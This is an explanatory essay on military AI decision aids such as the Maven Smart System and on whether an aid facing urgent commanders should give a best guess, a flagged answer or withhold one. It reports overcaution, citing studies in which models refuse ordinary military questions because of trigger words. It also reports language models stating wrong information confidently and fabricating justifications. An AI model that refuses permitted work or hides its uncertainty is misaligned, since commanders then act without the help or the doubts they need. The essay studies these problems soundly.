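# How an AI decision aid should act when commanders demand answers faster than verification allows

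## What a military decision aid does and why time runs short

A military decision aid is software that identifies, ranks or recommends while a person makes the decision. Armed forces use it to pick out possible targets in drone video, summarise intelligence reports and suggest which aircraft or missile battery should carry out a strike. Verifying an answer means checking it against evidence independent of what produced it, such as fresh imagery or a second sensor, and can take minutes or days. Commanders often want the answer sooner than that, so the software has to display something before verification is finished.

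Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish three functions of decision aids. An aid can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. If it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it may fire, whereas the same mistake by a decision aid causes harm only if a person acts on it. But decision aids are used across more of the targeting process, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage after an attack, so an error can enter long before anyone uses a weapon.

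Militaries have used simpler aids for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes rule-based programs that always return the same output for the same input, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer aids draw statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often struggle to follow how the aids get from input to output. The paper also questions the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps, when it sometimes weakens the user's judgment.

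### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with the narrow task of using computer vision to sift drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds the present system, which has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones, the Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026. By September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran, more than 100,000 people were using it, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

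*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of how Maven works. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents feed into one map. Computer-vision models scan live video and satellite feeds for military objects, and the program draws a yellow box around each possible target. The user can select a box, see which aircraft or batteries could strike the target, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result without leaving the program.

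Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, speed up the work around the decision rather than finding targets in the video, the reporter Katrina Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson gave the examples of sifting libraries of intelligence reports, drafting summaries, and proposing courses of action. Commanders can also have the combined system list targets by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Anthropic's model Claude filled the language model's role during the Iran war.

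A yellow box on a picture prompts the viewer to check the picture again. A written summary usually doesn't include the picture, and it reads just as smoothly when the evidence is thin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

### One target, from detection to approval

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a long vehicle in a walled yard, and a computer-vision model draws a box around it and labels it a missile launcher.

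An analyst should now confirm the label, but Maven makes this quick, so the check can be reduced to a single click. GZERO Media (2026) relays Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, knowing little about why the machine had flagged them.

The analyst can also compare the first source with another. Radar and intercepted signals appear on the same map, so this takes little effort, but someone has to suspect that the first source might be wrong. People in a hurry skip this check, and the screen doesn't show the omission because a target looks the same whether one sensor detected it or four.

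The vehicle then becomes an entry on a digital board whose columns stand for the stages of targeting. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a product brochure, describes two safeguards at this point. The software can warn users about the "decay time of intelligence", meaning how quickly information goes stale, and it can connect to the no-strike list, the military's register of places it must not attack. Either safeguard can fail without anyone noticing. If the file that calls the yard a military depot is two years old, a clinic that opened there last spring may be missing from both the file and the no-strike list. The warning helps only if somebody reads it and requests newer imagery, and the list protects only the places that somebody has entered.

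Next, the staff narrow the candidates to lawful targets, rank them by priority and send a request up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this sequence in the army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, where soldiers and engineers developed the system together. Palantir's board lets authorised users require extra approvals for sensitive targets, but a target that nobody has marked as sensitive goes through the ordinary process. A commander then approves the strike. This step remains even when all the earlier checks are missing, and the commander may have no way to tell. Someone could still check live video before launch, if there is time.

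In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson counted six points in the decision cycle where a human used to act. In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, she found computers replacing people at three of them, with a human supervising at one. People still made the final decision to strike. She also notes that US policy requires less than officials suggest when they speak of a "human in the loop". It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean supervision.

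### How much faster the process has become

In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank standing in the open on an army base, and the software passed the target to a Marine missile system. The hand-over took 743 minutes. By 2024 it took less than a minute, a general said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of one that had relied on more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq.

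Official claims about the Iran war are larger and vaguer. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that synchronising targeting across Central Command's region took hours instead of weeks. Presumably the seconds refer to single hand-overs of data, like the one the army timed, and the hours to getting many staffs to agree on a plan. For language models, GZERO Media reports a rise from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. CSIS also cites a fivefold gain, from an unnamed official in Manson's book, so both figures may well come from the same source.

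US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds, and about 13,000 in 38 days. These figures don't measure how long a person looked at any one target. Manson told Hendrix that the public would need to know how long the military takes over each decision, and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target, to judge whether it had struck targets faster than it could vet them.

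Faster handling of data could leave more time for checking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said that before such tools his people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour. That is plausible if staff use the saved time for analysis, but they could also use it to process more targets. Army leaders hope for 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 shared that load evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Breaking Defense reports that Stanley told a conference he wants human and machine to catch each other's mistakes, but 72 seconds gives the human little time to do so.

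### Where the deadline comes from

How much a delay costs depends on who or what has set the deadline.

When something fast is closing on a ship, its speed and distance determine how long the crew has to decide. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. The crew can't get a satellite image in that time, and if they wait for certainty, the ship may be hit. If the contact might be an aircraft, they can try identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that sends a signal and checks for a coded reply. The right code identifies a friendly aircraft, but a missing reply is inconclusive because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder wouldn't reply either.

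When a mobile missile launcher stops to fire, the forces hunting it have only minutes before it drives off. MITRE (2004), a non-profit that does engineering research for the US government, wrote of "significant threats of fleeting vulnerability". The drone may have time for a second pass, but analysts and lawyers won't have time for a full review. If the forces wait, they may lose the launcher, which may then fire on someone, though they may also find it again.

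Headquarters also creates some of the time pressure itself. A bunker or a warehouse will be in the same place tomorrow, so a two-minute deadline for deciding on one comes from a plan that calls for a certain number of targets a day. The thousand decisions an hour are an example of this. Commanders have reasons for the pace. Klare reports that US officials valued Maven's speed because it let them keep hitting Iranian forces before those could rebuild, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, spoke of deciding "faster than the enemy can react". Still, the command chose the rate, and it can usually hold back one doubtful building while the rest of the list goes ahead. The school in Minab that a US missile hit on the first day of the war was also a fixed site.

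The three cases can produce identical requests. An officer types "I need this now" whether a missile is in the air or a briefing starts at six, and an aid that receives only those words cannot determine the consequences of a delay.

### Three ways to answer, and one way to decline

In the walled yard example, the officer asks the aid whether the vehicle is a missile launcher and wants an answer within two minutes. The aid has the two-year-old report about the depot and a minute of video showing a shape that could be either a launcher or a mobile crane.

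The aid could reply "Missile launcher." This is a best guess, the single most likely answer, given at once with no statement of doubt. It could instead give a flagged answer, which states its probability and names the checks not yet made: "Probably a missile launcher, about 70 percent. The report on this yard is two years old and no second sensor has covered it." Or it could withhold, which means declining to answer one question for lack of evidence and saying so: "The evidence does not settle what this vehicle is. A radar pass might." Machine-learning papers call this abstention. By pointing to the radar, the aid also defers, which means passing the question to a further check. All three replies are based on the same evidence, but they differ in how much of the doubt they convey to the officer. The best guess leaves out the 30 percent chance that the vehicle is a crane.

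Withholding an answer until there is more evidence is easy to confuse with refusal, which means declining the task whatever the evidence. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about refusal, at the level of a contract. According to CSIS, Anthropic would not give up terms that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A commander who hears "cannot tell yet" as "will not help" may look for a more compliant system when another drone pass would have been enough to get an answer.

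The flagged answer depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Of a hundred answers given at 70 percent, about seventy should turn out correct. It also depends on the officer giving the number its proper weight. One officer may read "about 70 percent" as a yes, while another may take it as a sign that the aid is unreliable and stop listening to it. The first error is an example of automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, by following its errors or by missing what it fails to report. CSET lists it among the biases that commanders should watch for, especially under stress. The second is an example of algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment.

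## The case for giving a best guess at once

The officer watching the walled yard has two minutes to decide whether to order a strike or let the vehicle go. If the aid withholds its answer, the officer still has to choose, but with less information. People who favour giving a best guess would add that the officer may have been awake for twenty hours, while the software has already gone through every report on the yard.

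*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) supplies the premises of this argument, though it doesn't defend bare answers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that commanders have to make high-risk decisions under uncertainty, and that AI can process more information than a person, faster and without sleep. They also count missed opportunities as failures, alongside mistakes. The military thinking behind this is US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). The side that completes the loop sooner acts while its picture of the battlefield is still accurate, and its opponent has to respond to a situation that has already changed.

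The argument works only if the aid's guess is more accurate than the officer's own. Suppose the aid correctly identifies 80 vehicles in 100 and a tired officer gets 65 right. An officer who always follows the aid then makes 15 fewer errors. If the aid gets only 55 right, the officer does better without it, however little time is left. So anyone making this case needs accuracy figures for both the aid and tired officers on the kind of target in question.

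Waiting can also get people killed, because a launcher may fire again while analysts wait for a second image. In the early days of the 2026 war, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. By 11 March at least seven US troops had died, some of them in a drone attack on a site in Kuwait, and about 140 had been wounded. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and missile attacks by 90 percent since the war began. Quicker targeting may explain part of the drop, but Iran may also have been running out of missiles or saving them.

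Giving a best guess at once also leaves the commander to judge the risk. An aid that withholds every answer below, for example, 90 percent confidence applies a limit that somebody set months earlier without knowing what would be at stake. The commander knows what is at stake and answers for the result. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, US commanders distinguish AI that supports the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it. On their view, software that determines when an officer gets an answer already has some control over the kill chain.

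### Speed in current US policy

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the official position in an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that "speed wins" and told officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far a model behaves as its makers and users intend.

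Hegseth is mostly concerned with how fast the military adopts AI. He wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he lists slow testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. But he also ordered monthly reports on "operational cycle-time" for seven lead projects. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". People who must report their project's cycle time every month have a reason to drop checks that lengthen it.

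The Decoder reports that another strategy, for warships and Marine units, repeats the trade-off between slowness and imperfect alignment. It calls for language models that keep working when an enemy jams or cuts communications. This supports giving a best guess, since a crew that can't reach a second sensor or an analyst gains nothing by waiting for either.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump also claimed that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* stresses the memorandum's demand for "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". The text supports both readings,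 but "verification" there means testing a system, and a well-tested system can still be wrong about a particular yard. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI use in the military chain of command. That fits the claim that risk is the commander's responsibility, although the relevant passage is mainly about civil liberties and privacy.

Admiral Cooper's statement of 11 March is also narrower than it sounds. He said that AI tools can cut data-sifting processes from hours, and sometimes days, to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. KBSI's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* reports that Air Force special operations troops in the same war used AI "bots" to turn top secret intelligence into a lower-classified version within seconds, so that they could share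 it more easily with drone operators. This kind of speed gives operators more information to check a target against. Neither Cooper nor the two policy documents recommend answering before anyone has checked. A general preference for speed justifies that only if the delay would do more harm than the check would prevent, which varies enormously from target to target.

### From an incoming missile to a fixed building

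The case is strongest when a missile is approaching a ship. Since the 1980s, the US air defence systems Aegis and Patriot have included rule-based programs that can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch that mode on. The military has therefore accepted that in some situations a machine should act on its best guess without a person approving it. With 50 seconds until impact, the crew has no time for an outside check. The question is also fairly narrow, because radar measures speed, height and course directly, and few harmless objects fly towards a warship at 300 metres a second just above the waves. An aircraft at medium height is much harder to identify, and in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that its crew mistook for an attacking fighter.

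A strike on a warehouse, at the other end of the range, leaves time for checks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the cycle by which US forces plan air strikes, which needs 72 hours of lead time to coordinate aircraft and crews. If the staff add a warehouse to that cycle on Monday and the aircraft takes off on Thursday, getting an answer in two seconds doesn't make the strike happen sooner, and the staff have time to get fresh imagery. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want AI to shorten the cycle, which would leave less time for checks unless commanders reserved some. Their examples of tactical mistakes are both attacks on buildings: the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which NATO bombed in 1999, and the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which a US aircraft attacked in 2015. Staffs made those mistakes without today's AI, so leaving the decision to people alone doesn't guarantee safety either.

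Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that the laws of war forbid some attacks and permit others, but never oblige an army to strike every lawful target. A commander who leaves a doubtful warehouse for another day breaks no rule. Shereshevsky worries that software removes a practical limit on attacks. A human team might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, but an AI system could produce fifty a day, and an army that can strike them all may do so. To argue that waiting would get people killed, a commander would need to identify the danger the warehouse poses tonight. Sometimes it does pose one, for example if it holds the drones for the next attack.

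The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calculates that the opening of the Iran war left less than 48 seconds of human review per target. The figure matches 12 hours divided by about 900 strikes, so it measures the pace of the attack. Staffs can prepare target lists before a war, so the real review time per target may have been far longer. Still, Washington chose when to start. Hitting many sites before the enemy can scatter is a good military reason for a fast opening, but this applies much more to launchers than to buildings.

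### Is faster targeting also more precise?

An unchecked answer is less worrying if AI makes strikes more accurate as well as faster, as Trump's memorandum suggests. The best public test so far comes from Somalia, where Maven's computer vision arrived at an airbase in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the British monitoring group Airwars, compares the strikes attributed to US forces, and the civilian harm reported from them, in the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

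| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of harmful strikes is based on small numbers, roughly nine harmful strikes before and a little over thirty after. If the underlying share had not changed, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in four.

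But earlier in 2017 Trump had also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each. A senior Somali security official also said in The Nation's *Death From Above* that there wasn't enough intelligence on the ground to justify the strikes. Strikes had begun to climb in the spring, so the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules.

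A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes. A researcher would have to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon keeps secret which ones used it. Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role from a large enough sample is "nigh impossible". The Iran war won't help much, because it offers few strikes without Maven for comparison. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes there.

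The software has also changed since 2017. The first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this, but they don't show that Maven increased harm, and they provide little information about the 2026 version. In the part of its reply that Bot Mutiny quotes, Palantir says its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" and doesn't dispute the counts. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

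The military had contested such counts before. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had killed two Somali civilians, a woman and a child, in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that an official dismissed Amnesty International's findings on earlier strikes as incorrect. Maven had almost no harm to raise or lower if the command's count is right, but if Airwars is right, the military was missing most of the errors it would need to know about to judge whether its targeting had improved.

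### What a bare answer leaves out

Critics object that a best guess looks the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026) that targeting systems chain several algorithms together, each passing its flaws on to the next, and that people tend to accept the result without corroborating it. If an answer depends on three stages, each right 90 percent of the time with independent errors, it is right only 73 percent of the time, but the officer who receives it sees just one label.

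A 2019 strike in Syria shows how little a commander may learn from a correct label. During the US raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi identifies the people inside as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. Troops were in a compound 300 metres away, so the commander had reason to hurry. The software had correctly detected a vehicle but hadn't established who was in it. What else the commander knew is not public.

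Commanders need to know which of an aid's answers rest on thin evidence. Defenders of the best guess can reply that every commander already knows that machines make mistakes, but an overall error rate doesn't show which answers are weak. Suppose an aid gives 100 answers, 80 on good evidence that are right 95 percent of the time and 20 on thin evidence that are right 45 percent of the time. It is right 85 times in all. An officer who knows that record will treat each answer given without a warning as 85 percent reliable, including the 20 that are more likely to be wrong than right. Defenders want to leave the judgment of risk to commanders, but the officer can't make that judgment without knowing which 20 those are. Defenders can also reply that a warning attached to every answer soon goes unread, which is a good reason to keep warnings rare and specific.

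A commander may not trust an answer given without its grounds. In an experiment by Shereshevsky and two colleagues, participants were less willing to approve a strike based on information from a decision aid than from a human intelligence officer, especially when many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference. This is a single study, and Shereshevsky urges caution about it, but it suggests that leaving out the grounds can lead a commander to disregard a good recommendation.

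Reading a caveat such as "About 70 percent, no second sensor" takes perhaps two seconds, which matters to a ship's crew with 50 seconds left but hardly at all to a staff planning Thursday's strikes. Even on the ship, the display could show doubt without text by drawing a dashed box around a doubtful contact and solid boxes around the others.

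## The case for withholding an answer until it is checked

Supporters of withholding start from the law of war, which requires the attacker to establish what a target is. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under its rules, an AI's unchecked label of "missile launcher" is a poor basis for striking a vehicle in a walled yard if there is still time to check it with a radar pass.

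### What the law requires in case of doubt

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to presume so. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If it becomes clear after the order that the target is not military, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack.

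How much checking this requires depends on how "feasible" is interpreted. Governments commonly take it to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A ten-minute radar pass is feasible before a strike on a warehouse but not when a missile is 50 seconds away. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions", and the detailed rules apply where an attack may harm civilians on land. So the duty to check is strictest for strikes against fixed sites.

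The treaty sets no threshold for doubt. Britain declared when it ratified the treaty in 1998 that the presumption in Article 50 applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. On that reading, a 30 percent chance that someone is a civilian may or may not be enough. The presumption about objects also fits a clinic in the yard better than it fits the vehicle, because it depends on what an object is normally used for, and the officer doesn't know what the vehicle is.

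The protocol binds 175 states, including most of NATO. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel and India never did either, so it did not bind the United States or Iran in the 2026 war. According to the American Branch of the International Law Association (2016), the US government's main objection was that the treaty might give fighters from non-state groups the privileges of regular soldiers, not that it required verification, and the government decided in 1986 not to ratify. Customary law, meaning rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty, binds non-members too, and lawyers widely count the duty to verify among those rules.

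The presumption of civilian status was more contentious, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law contained one. Under a July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. That moves the American position much closer to the treaty, but an officer could argue that a 70 percent estimate already "indicates" a launcher.

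All these duties fall on people. They require the officer to wait for a feasible check, and the aid could support that by withholding its answer or by giving one that names the missing check. Withholding is preferable only if seeing an answer, even one with a warning, makes the officer less likely to wait.

### What a reasonable commander may rely on

Lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a trained and competent commander would have decided in good faith with the information known at the time. An honest mistake based on good information can therefore be lawful. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) asks what happens to this standard when much of the information comes from a decision aid. Her main concern is proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. She argues that a commander may use an aid's estimates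 but must personally weigh the harm against the advantage. A commander who adopts the aid's output without questioning it can make an unlawful decision even though the output supports it.

Dorsey describes how target lists can grow so long that staff skip verification entirely, and how an early estimate can anchor later judgments, pulling them towards it even after new information suggests a different answer. Anchoring is the best reason to withhold an answer rather than give a flagged one, because an officer told "about 70 percent" has a number to anchor on, unlike one told "cannot tell yet".

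Dorsey also distrusts numbers that become cut-offs. Some militaries have used a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may approve a strike without asking a superior. Staff could use an aid's stated probability the same way, for example by treating 70 percent as a pass mark. But Dorsey offers no experiment showing that commanders anchor on an aid's estimates. Her remedies are training and safeguards for human judgment, and she doesn't propose that aids withhold answers.

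Scarce time makes it harder to question the output. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish time that is inherently short from time that commanders make short. Their example of inherently short time is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, so somebody would have to check every alarm. Those checks could use up the extra thinking time that supporters of AI hope faster detection would give leaders. If the software saved three minutes and the check took five, leaders would have two minutes less than before.

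Amoroso and colleagues use press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza to illustrate time scarcity that commanders create. An anonymous source told reporters that he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a program called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. According to the reports, about 10 percent of the program's identifications were wrong, and some of the people misidentified had little or no connection to militants. At that rate, about 100 names in a list of 1,000 would be wrong, and checking only the target's sex would miss every man among them. Another source said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that Lavender is a database and that analysts examine each target independently.

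People in that position can still reject a recommendation, but they have little time to find a reason and a strong incentive not to look for one. An officer who wrongly overrides the machine takes the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the machine. If the aid gave no recommendation, officers would have nothing to approve in 20 seconds, and someone would have to examine the evidence. This would help only while the command tolerated the delay. Amoroso and colleagues therefore aim their proposals at militaries and governments. They want better interface design, clear responsibility within the chain of command and training against bias, preferably under a treaty.

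Witnesses raised similar worries before Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, saying that a human's approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026). The five listed witnesses included people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026). In June, Human Rights Watch (2026) had called for the speed and scale of military AI to stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". The same month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Congress to require that a human approve every target, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

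The Pentagon's existing directive covers autonomous weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports on a congressional proposal that would add some governance of decision aids, including those used for strike planning. A minimum review time would be a more direct response to the pressure Amoroso and colleagues describe than withholding answers, because it would bind the commanders who set the pace. An army could meet that requirement with any of the three kinds of answer.

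### When holding fire is the safe default

Safety engineers often design equipment so that a fault leaves it in a harmless state. On many railways, a broken track circuit turns the signal red and the trains stop. The equivalent in targeting would be not to strike when evidence is missing. A commander who holds off because a warehouse might be a clinic can strike it the next day if the doubt proves unfounded, but cannot undo a strike on a clinic.

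A red signal works because a stopped train is usually safe. An airliner can't stop in the air, so engineers give it duplicate controls that keep working after a fault. A ship with a missile 50 seconds away is more like the airliner, and withholding an answer there may leave the crew worse off than giving them a doubtful guess. A mobile launcher falls somewhere in between, and how safe it is to wait depends on whether a drone can keep following it.

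Withholding an answer doesn't always mean holding fire. Air defence crews work under standing orders about when they may shoot. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, so if the aid can't identify a contact, the crew waits. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly, so without an answer they could shoot down one of their own aircraft. The wording of a question can have a similar effect. If a hurried officer asks whether there is a clinic in the yard and the aid withholds its answer, the officer may take that as a no. Anyone who wants withholding to be the safe default therefore has to design the orders and the questions along with the software.

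### What happens if the aid withholds too often

An officer who can't get an answer from one tool may turn to another. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often soldiers do this, but the Pentagon has changed suppliers over a related issue. After Anthropic insisted on contractual limits, OpenAI quickly signed a deal that, according to Human Rights Watch, allowed "any lawful use" of its products. A customer who dislikes refusals may also be impatient with an answer of "cannot tell yet."

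Users may also learn to ignore the aid when it withholds an answer. Suppose it withholds on 50 vehicles in a month and later imagery shows that 45 of them were launchers. The staff will conclude that "cannot tell" usually means yes. If they then strike without waiting, they will be wrong about one vehicle in ten, and the aid will prevent none of those errors. Withholding has to be reserved for weak evidence, but some training methods make models withhold far too often.

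Others object that software should not obstruct a lawful order. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that at a House roundtable in April, Representative John McGuire worried that an AI system's "moral" conclusions could stop US forces from taking lethal action. This objection is to refusal. An aid that reports it can't tell a crane from a launcher has made no moral judgment, and the officer can still order the strike. But the objection applies if a developer sets the required confidence so high that the aid almost never answers questions about targets.

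### How often models decline military questions

Refusal rates vary widely across published tests, mostly because researchers chose different questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked US Army veterans to write 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put these questions to 31 public models. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another model sorted the flagged replies into refusals, evasions and admissions of missing knowledge.

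In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. They counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal. They had reviewed the questions by hand to avoid violent content, so that single words would not trigger safety filters.

| | FitzGerald and colleagues | Johns and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
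| Questions | 221, chosen as likely to trigger refusal | 519, reviewed to avoid violent content |
| Public models tested | 31 | 21 |
| Lowest refusal rate | 25.8% (DeepSeek R1) | 0% (most models) |
| Highest refusal rate | 98.2% (Nova 2 Lite) | 1.7% (Qwen 3 Next 80B) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.7% | 0% |

Neither test measures the rate an officer would see in ordinary use. The veterans' questions were meant to be common ones, but FitzGerald and colleagues picked them because models were likely to refuse them. The team also works for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and has an interest in showing that public models refuse too much. The multiple-choice questions resemble a law exam more than a request for help with a target. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and armed forces may use versions with different safeguards.

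Johns and colleagues argue that even rare refusals matter because they cluster around serious subjects, such as when soldiers may open fire, and leave a person to continue without help. Some models apparently reacted to words like "engage" and "hostile intent". Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 2,390 real requests from a student cyber-defence competition, where models refused requests with security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. A refusal triggered by vocabulary doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence, so it can't protect anyone from a misidentified target.

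Wrong answers were also far more common than refusals in the ARMOR test. The best models answered an average of 95.4 percent of the 519 questions correctly, got about 24 wrong, and refused none. Johns and colleagues didn't offer "not sure" as an option, so the test can't show whether the models would have withheld their wrong answers.

FitzGerald and colleagues come closer to measuring withholding, because they counted replies that admitted a lack of knowledge separately. On the veterans' questions, no public model gave such a reply more than 0.8 percent of the time. The team also had a model generate 1,047 further questions, many of which were unanswerable. For example, one was about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment but did not name the carrier. Even on this set, every public model refused on safety grounds more often than it admitted to missing information,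 and the highest rate of admission was about 12 percent. Such an admission would help an officer decide what to check, which a safety refusal does not.

### Who should set the threshold

An aid that withholds answers needs a confidence threshold below which it gives none. A Pentagon document suggests how the military might want to set it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract papers, released after a lawsuit, that define special OpenAI models for national security as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording and the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also denies the phrase appears in any active contract, although a government lawyer had at first confirmed the document was the final version. The corresponding passage in a later agreement, signed on 27 February, is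 entirely blacked out, so outsiders can't tell what replaced the phrase.

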